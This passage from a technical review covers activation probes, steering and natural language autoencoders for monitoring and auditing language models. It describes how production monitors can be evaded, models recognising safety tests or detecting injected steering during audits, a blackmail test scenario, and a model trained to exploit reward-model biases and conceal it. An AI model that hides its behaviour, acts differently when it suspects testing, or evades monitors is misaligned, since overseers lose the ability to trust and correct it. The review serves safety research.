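Not much of this gap can confidently be attributed to the concepts, because Steerling differs from the other models in several ways. The others used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and different data, and only LLaDA is also a diffusion model. A cleaner comparison would train an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the concept module.

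Madsen and colleagues did make paired comparisons at smaller sizes. They found that the module slightly shifted how loss improves with computing power, and that the shift did not grow with scale. For diffusion models, the fitted loss fell in proportion to computing power raised to −0.053 without the module and −0.072 with it. The list of concepts is the same length at every size, so the module takes up 89 per cent of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only about 4 per cent at 8 billion. This makes the smallest models unusually bad and the improvement look faster, so the steeper fall does not mean that models with the module will eventually overtake those without it.

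In the paired runs of 10 billion tokens, teaching the model to respond to steering had little effect on its scores on five benchmarks. Some rose and others fell, none by more than 1.6 points.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it writes

Ordinary models already contain pairs of detectors and steering vectors, in the neurons of their MLPs. Each neuron computes one of the hidden numbers that weight an MLP's fixed vectors. Leaving out the nonlinear part, what neuron j adds to the residual stream is

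(wⱼ·h)kⱼ

where wⱼ holds its input weights and kⱼ is the vector it writes. This has the same form as the general formula for detecting, flipping and steering, with w = wⱼ, v = kⱼ and b = 0.

The two vectors can differ. With wⱼ = (1, 0) and kⱼ = (0, 2), the activation (3, 1) makes the neuron fire at 3 and write (0, 6). A researcher should read the neuron's activation to detect what it responds to, but add kⱼ to reproduce its effect, because adding wⱼ would change the first coordinate instead of the second. A name based on the texts that make a neuron fire can therefore be accurate but misleading about what happens when someone increases its activation. The attention head in GPT-2 that responds to a repeated word by making that word less likely shows how far a component's effect can differ from what it responds to.

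Reversing a neuron by changing the sign of its activation also assumes that the vector it then writes, −kⱼ, represents the opposite concept. This may not hold in the MLPs of most current models, where a neuron's activation is the product of two separate readings. The activation can be positive or negative in ordinary use, and the two signs may have unrelated functions.

Nalagatla and colleagues measured how well single neurons detect their 175 word categories, using only the sign of each neuron's activation. The best neuron for each concept had an average AUC of 0.79 to 0.86, depending on the model. Patterns over many neurons did much better, reaching 0.97 to 0.99, about the same as patterns in the residual stream. A single neuron's full activation might detect a concept better than its sign does. The researchers do not claim that these neurons cause the model to write about a concept, and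 did not use them for steering.

Some behaviours depend on far fewer neurons. Kazemi and colleagues found refusal neurons that each serve for both detection and control, though switching refusal off suppresses the behaviour rather than reversing it.

GPT-6 Astra chose which neurons to edit in the small Qwen model by what they write, while Barry's more compact version of the edit chose them by when they fire. Knowing when a neuron fires can therefore make an edit smaller, even if the edit doesn't become much stronger.

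Both the refusal neurons and Astra's edit weaken something the model already does. These results are good evidence that neurons can control behaviour, but poor evidence that increasing a neuron's activation adds a chosen amount of a concept to fluent text. Showing that would require the tests used for any steering vector, run at several strengths and compared with a vector trained to add the concept.

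### The three representations compared

| | Sign patterns | Steerling-8B | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects | Signs in the residual stream | A trained score for each concept | The neuron's activation |
| Suppresses | The same signs, inverted | The concept's vector, subtracted, and lower logits for its words | Less activity, or a changed output vector |
| Steers | Signs taken from the output matrix | The concept's vector | The vector the neuron writes |
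| Main assumption | Each dimension's sign has a meaning | The labels are right and the scores matter to the prediction | One neuron has one effect |

Of the three methods, sign patterns have been tested most broadly for detection, but they have the narrowest evidence for reversal, which consists of logits for five categories of words. Steerling has the most careful steering test, which covers 72 concepts, compares steering with prompting and includes a paired run that isolates the effect of steering practice. Its detection results are the hardest to interpret. The evidence for neurons comes from a few behaviours in which one neuron or a small group has an unusually large effect, and there is no reason to expect the same of most concepts.

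The concepts also differ. Nalagatla and colleagues mostly used categories of words, and most of Steerling's concepts are subjects that a text can be about. A method can steer towards either by making certain words more likely. But true and false statements use the same words, so success in steering towards concepts such as fruit or publishing is weak evidence that any of these methods could flip a model's judgement of whether Chicago is in Canada.

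## The evidence needed on deployed models

AI companies now run detectors on the activations of models in public use, and they steer new models in audits before release. A researcher running a study chooses the texts and the model, but in deployment users choose the texts, some of them try to get past the detector, and the developer keeps updating the model.

### Probes in production

Google DeepMind uses probes on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, mainly because probes are cheap to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the first. A probe works on activations the model computes anyway, so it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier.

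Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as a classifier, had a slightly lower weighted error than the selected probe (2.04 per cent against 2.64). Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe when they were spread over a conversation or rewritten as stories, but the probe missed half as many long attacks and about a quarter as many attacks that used known jailbreaks.

Kramár and colleagues therefore combined them. The system passes a request if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, treats it as an attack if the score is above an upper threshold, and lets Flash decide the cases in between. With Flash deciding 8 per cent of cases, the combination had a lower error than either classifier alone. The error margins are wide and overlap, so the saving in cost is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

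If 15 out of 100 attacks score below the probe's lower threshold, they never reach Flash, and the system will miss at least those 15 however good Flash is. A developer therefore has to measure how many attacks fall below that threshold, including attacks by people who know about the probe. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do little to stop attackers who adapt to the defence. Of the 16 classifiers they compared, only one missed fewer than 2 per cent of attacks with known jailbreaks, and it also flagged 44 per cent of long harmless prompts.

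They trained each kind of probe 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest validation error. Its test error was on average 0.8 percentage points lower than the median version's. A probe retrained on the same data with the same settings can therefore perform differently, so it needs its own test.

Anthropic's classifiers also use a probe first and a language model for doubtful cases, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a review of recent papers. Google's probe uses one middle layer and only the user's input, while Anthropic's classifiers use all layers and assess the input together with the response. Anthropic applied them to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and they held up well when testers tried to break them. According to the review, both systems target misuse by users, and neither addresses a model that learns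 to evade its own probe.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) lists several open problems with a newer set of probes. A judge model supplied the labels, and passages it left unlabelled were excluded from both training and evaluation. If those passages are the hard ones, error rates on real traffic will be higher than the measured rates. The probes apply one fixed policy to one model, and nobody has yet shown that they transfer to other deployed systems.

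OpenAI monitors its own agents as well as its users. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that begins with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews cases, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response. According to the commentary *Rogue AI Agents*, the probes inspect activations at every token the model generates and pass on worrying signals. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has people try to defeat the monitors.

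Recorded incidents are real but few. If a monitor catches all of 20 recorded incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Simulated attacks provide more cases, but they may differ from what an agent would do unprompted. Audits of traffic can reveal incidents that the monitor missed, if someone also examines conversations it did not flag. Random sampling works poorly for this when the behaviour is rare. If the monitor misses one case per million conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it. Sampling mostly from scores just below the threshold would improve the odds, but it would not help find cases with very low scores.

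### Reading activations as text

With a probe, a developer can answer only one question, chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in ordinary words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built NLAs for three Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026).

Each NLA consists of two further-trained copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's vector in a fixed prompt, and writes a short explanation. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and computes an activation ĥ from it. Training adjusts both to reduce the average of |h − ĥ|², the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The researchers measure quality as

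1 − (average |h − ĥ|²) / (average |h − μ|²)

where μ is the average activation. Always returning μ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished NLAs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Nobody knows what an activation contains, so no one can check an explanation directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a summary for general readers, says the researchers therefore count an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. But training rewards accurate reconstruction, so it is not independent evidence that an explanation is true. The two copies of the model could have developed a code in which words no longer have their ordinary meaning. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the points in the explanations, paraphrased them or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning seems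 to carry most of the information.

The explanations still contain many false statements. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage doesn't mention. Statements about the general theme were right more often than names and quotations, and statements that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Readers can check these statements against the passage, but they can't check claims about the model's unstated reasoning this way, so the error rate for those claims is unknown.

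Anthropic bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey (2026) cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The argument for using them anyway is that examining a model's output and written reasoning, the alternative, may be getting worse as a way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

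An unreliable monitor can still add protection if it catches cases that others miss. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning and a monitor of activations each catch 80 per cent of incidents. Together they catch 96 per cent if their misses are independent, but only 80 per cent if they miss the same incidents. The most informative test of a second monitor therefore uses incidents that the first one missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

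### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it used NLAs mainly to suggest explanations for odd behaviour. It then checked those explanations by other means.

Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that mentioned vodka got a reply in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian even at tokens before "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, references to the eventual language appeared well before the model used it, while references to other languages stayed near zero.

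This made the researchers suspect a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. These examples are good independent support because they exist whatever the NLA's explanations contain. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

In a second case, the user asked the model to run a calculation with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that rather than the tool. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual autoencoder features contribute to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active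 while the model processed the question, and it contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92.

The explanations also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph supports the account of the arithmetic but provides no evidence about deception, so the conclusion about planning rests on the NLA alone.

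After the audit, they used an NLA to attempt something close to a flip. A system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earn a reward, and the user then asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even one. The researchers took the explanation of an activation in the system prompt, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. With Δ as the difference between the two reconstructions, the edit was

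h′ = h + α|h|Δ / |Δ|

so α sets the size of the push relative to the length of the original activation. They applied it at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a push along a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

The experiment has a predicted answer, a random control and a check for damage, but it does not show whether the edit reversed the information about rewards or erased it. Without the system prompt, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number, so erasing the information would produce the same result. A better test would start with a prompt that penalises even numbers and change "penalised" to "rewarded". The model should then switch from odd to even, which erasure could not explain.

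Such control was partial in an earlier experiment on a rhyming couplet. The explanation at the end of the first line indicated that the model was going to end the second line with "rabbit". Replacing the explanation's rabbit-related words with mouse-related ones, and steering with the difference, changed the rhyme in only about half of the attempts. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

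To test the method on a problem with a known answer, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted fault. Its training data included invented documents about biases in reward models, which score a model's responses during training. Further training taught it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. A language-model agent then had to find the cause of this behavior. Agents with an NLA could find it without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But NLAs did not help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and the choice of layer was critical. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned reward-model bias, but one trained on a layer two thirds of the way through did not.

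### Lowering the sense of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well because it has recognised the test. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model learns that an engineer is going to replace it and that he is having an affair. The scenario tests whether the model will use the affair to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 didn't. In one conversation, its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but the NLA's explanations included the phrase "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

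To see how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of a model's responses. A grader model read the explanation for each token and flagged the response if any of them suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a test. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. It also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations from inside Anthropic, both about designing evaluations.

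The absolute rates mean little, because they depend on how many tokens the researchers sample. If each explanation independently had a 0.1 per cent chance of being flagged, 5 per cent of responses would count. If the chance were 1 per cent, 39 per cent would. Sampling can also miss obvious cases. On the blackmail scenario, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, probably because those statements took up a small part of responses thousands of tokens long.

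Anthropic also used steering in the audit to reduce this sense of being tested. Each steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying it was being tested and on a matched control prompt. Anthropic subtracted these vectors at every layer, at strengths of up to 0.1 times the average length of an activation in the middle of the model, which generally left the text coherent. Of the nine safety evaluations run this way, six showed almost no signs of test awareness even without steering, leaving little to reduce. On the other three, both the NLA measure and the model's open statements of test awareness fell steadily as the strength increased.

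In a separate experiment on six evaluations, adding the vectors at a strength of 0.1 raised the NLA measure and subtracting them lowered it. This evidence is partly circular, because the NLA's explanations may just describe the added vector. The fall in open statements is better evidence, because the model itself writes those statements.

In another check, without steering, the researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The NLA measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though some of the differences were small enough to be noise. If steering and realistic prompts change the model's behaviour in the same way, the change is unlikely to come only from the steering vector or only from the wording.

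Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their measure of test awareness is valid, but an audit must also test whether the model behaves differently when it is less aware of being tested. If harmful behaviour increases, the usual random-direction control shows how much of the increase comes from simply disturbing the model. Even an increase specific to the steering vector might occur because the vector directly weakened safety training, so it is important that the steering results agree with those from the realistic prompts.

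If steering doesn't change the model's behaviour, the result is harder to interpret. The model may behave well whether or not it recognises a test, or the steering may have been too weak to stop it recognising one.

### Models that report being steered

Steering-based audits usually assume that a model cannot detect when someone has altered its activations. If it can, the alteration is a sign of a test, since ordinary users can't add vectors to the activations of a model on a company's servers. The model could then behave well because it detected the intervention that was supposed to hide the test.

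In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open chat models to report whether someone had injected a vector and to name its concept. They used 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, reported 95.5 per cent of the injections and named the concept in 71.2 per cent. No trained model reported an injection when there was none.

They then tested whether this ability protects a model. They asked five of the seven models factual questions while steering each towards a particular wrong answer. The table shows the percentage of injections the models reported and the percentage of trials in which they gave the wrong answer, averaged over six steering strengths.

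| Model | Reported, before training | Reported, after | Wrong answer, before | Wrong answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 14.1 | 39.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 21.2 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0 | 50.0 | 33.0 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 | 42.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6 | 85.5 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

All five models became easier to steer, but learning to report steering may not be the reason. The original models often produced garbled text at high steering strengths, and garbled text cannot contain the intended wrong answer. The training also did damage, lowering Gemma's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 82.8 to 13.0 per cent. Models given the same amount of training on an unrelated task would make a better comparison.

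Fonseca Rivera and Africa also derive how easy a push should be to detect. If activations for ordinary text vary with covariance matrix Σ, the strength of the signal is

α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

The signal therefore doubles when the strength α doubles, and it is larger in directions where activations normally vary little. A push of 2 gives a signal of 1 where the standard deviation is 2, and a signal of 4 where it is 0.5. However, the trained models reported a narrower range of vectors than this formula allows. They reported mean-difference vectors like those used in training and vectors from other methods that pointed in similar directions, but hardly ever those with a cosine similarity to the mean difference below 0.3. An auditor could thus avoid this detector by computing the steering vector differently, but would have to test that on the model in question.

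Some models report injections without being trained to do so. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells a model that there is a 50 per cent chance of an injected thought and asks whether it detects one. At an injection strength of 2, Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8 per cent of injections, with no false alarms. The version of Gemma without chat training said yes about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was an injection. In OLMo 3.1 32B, for which every training stage is public, the ability appeared when the developers trained the model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

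A model may also register an injection without reporting it. According to the same paper, features soon after the injected layer respond to the injection and suppress later features that otherwise make the model answer "no". Removing Gemma's refusal direction raised the share of injections it reported from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and the false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 per cent. A model's "no" is therefore weak evidence that nobody has steered it.

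Changing the sign of a vector doesn't reliably hide it either. The researchers took pairs of concepts whose vectors the model often reported, subtracted one vector from the other in each order, and steered with each result. The model reported both results in 23.3 per cent of pairs.

These experiments don't show that current models can recognize audits. Most asked the model directly about injections. When the prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, it detected fewer injections and raised more false alarms. A model that reports an injection also won't necessarily behave better because of it. The experiments typically added one vector at one layer, while Anthropic's audit steered every layer at a low strength, and nobody seems to have measured how often models notice that. But the ability to notice injections arises in training that developers repeat for every release,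 so a low detection rate in one model is weak evidence that the next model's rate will be low.

An auditor can check whether the model detects steering by running the test under three conditions: no steering, the steering vector, and a random vector of equal length. In each condition, the auditor asks some copies of the model whether they report an injection and searches the written reasoning of the others for remarks about tampering. If such reports and remarks are more common with steering, good behaviour under steering is no longer strong evidence of good behaviour in ordinary use.

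### Side effects across all traffic

A steering vector that is always on affects every response, whereas a detector changes nothing until it raises an alarm. Suppose that 100 out of a million conversations would show an unwanted behaviour, and that steering prevents it in 80 of them but spoils 0.5 per cent of the conversations that wouldn't show it, or about 5,000. In a test set of 1,000 conversations, half with the behaviour, the same vector would fix 400 and spoil two or three. It would therefore get excellent test results even though it spoils far more conversations than it fixes in deployment.

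Small side effects are also hard to measure. If steering raises the share of wrong answers from 5 to 5.5 per cent, a test needs about 31,000 responses with steering and 31,000 without for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. Using the same prompts in both groups reduces the number needed, but a benchmark with a few hundred questions would usually miss the effect.

One remedy is to steer only when a detector flags a conversation. Suppose that, in the example above, a detector catches 90 per cent of cases and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other conversations. The system then steers about 1,090 conversations, prevents the behaviour in 72 instead of 80, and spoils about 5 instead of 5,000. The developer has to validate the detector and the steering separately, and also test them together, because the flagged conversations may respond to steering differently from average ones.

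Flipping also risks pushing some of the 1,000 false alarms towards the behaviour, so it is more useful for testing what a model relies on than for correcting its output.

Updating the model puts all of this evidence in doubt, because probes, steering vectors and NLAs all depend on the activations of the model they were built for. Steering strengths need particular care because they do not transfer reliably between models. Changing only the system prompt or adding a tool leaves the weights unchanged but still changes the activations, so at least a short retest is sensible.

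### Minimum tests for each use

In the table, P marks steps that developers have reported taking with their own models, and I marks inferences from the research.

| Operation | Claim | Minimum tests | What invalidates them | When to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect with a probe | The score picks out the behaviour in real traffic with few enough false alarms | Separate error rates for new kinds of input (P); attempts to evade it (P); audits of live traffic (P); enough harmless texts to support the claimed false-alarm rate (I) | Choosing the threshold on the test data (I); leaving out texts that are hard to label (I) | After any change to the model or the probe, or when users' inputs change (I) |
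| Detect by translating activations into text | The explanation describes information in the activation | Comparison with the input text (P); support from an independent method (P); a model with a planted fault (P) | Relying on reconstruction quality (I) or on one specific detail (P) | For every new model or layer (I) |
| Flip | The model uses the concept, and reversing it changes what depends on it and little else | A random vector and a check for damage (P); an answer predicted in advance, both directions and unrelated questions (I) | A predicted answer that erasure would also produce (I); leaving out unreadable responses (I) | For every new model, layer or type of prompt (I) |
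| Steer in an audit | Behaviour changes because the model's sense of being tested changes | Several strengths and a check for coherence (P); realistic prompts without steering (P); harmful behaviour under random vectors (I); a check for whether the model notices (I) | Measuring success only along the steering vector (I); signs that the model has noticed the steering (I) | After each round of training (I) |
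| Steer in a product | The output has more of the concept, at an acceptable cost across all traffic | Comparison with a good prompt (I); large samples of ordinary traffic (I); safety tests and other languages at the chosen strength (I) | A test set in which the behaviour is much more common than in use (I) | After changes to the model, the strength, the system prompt or any other steering vector (I) |
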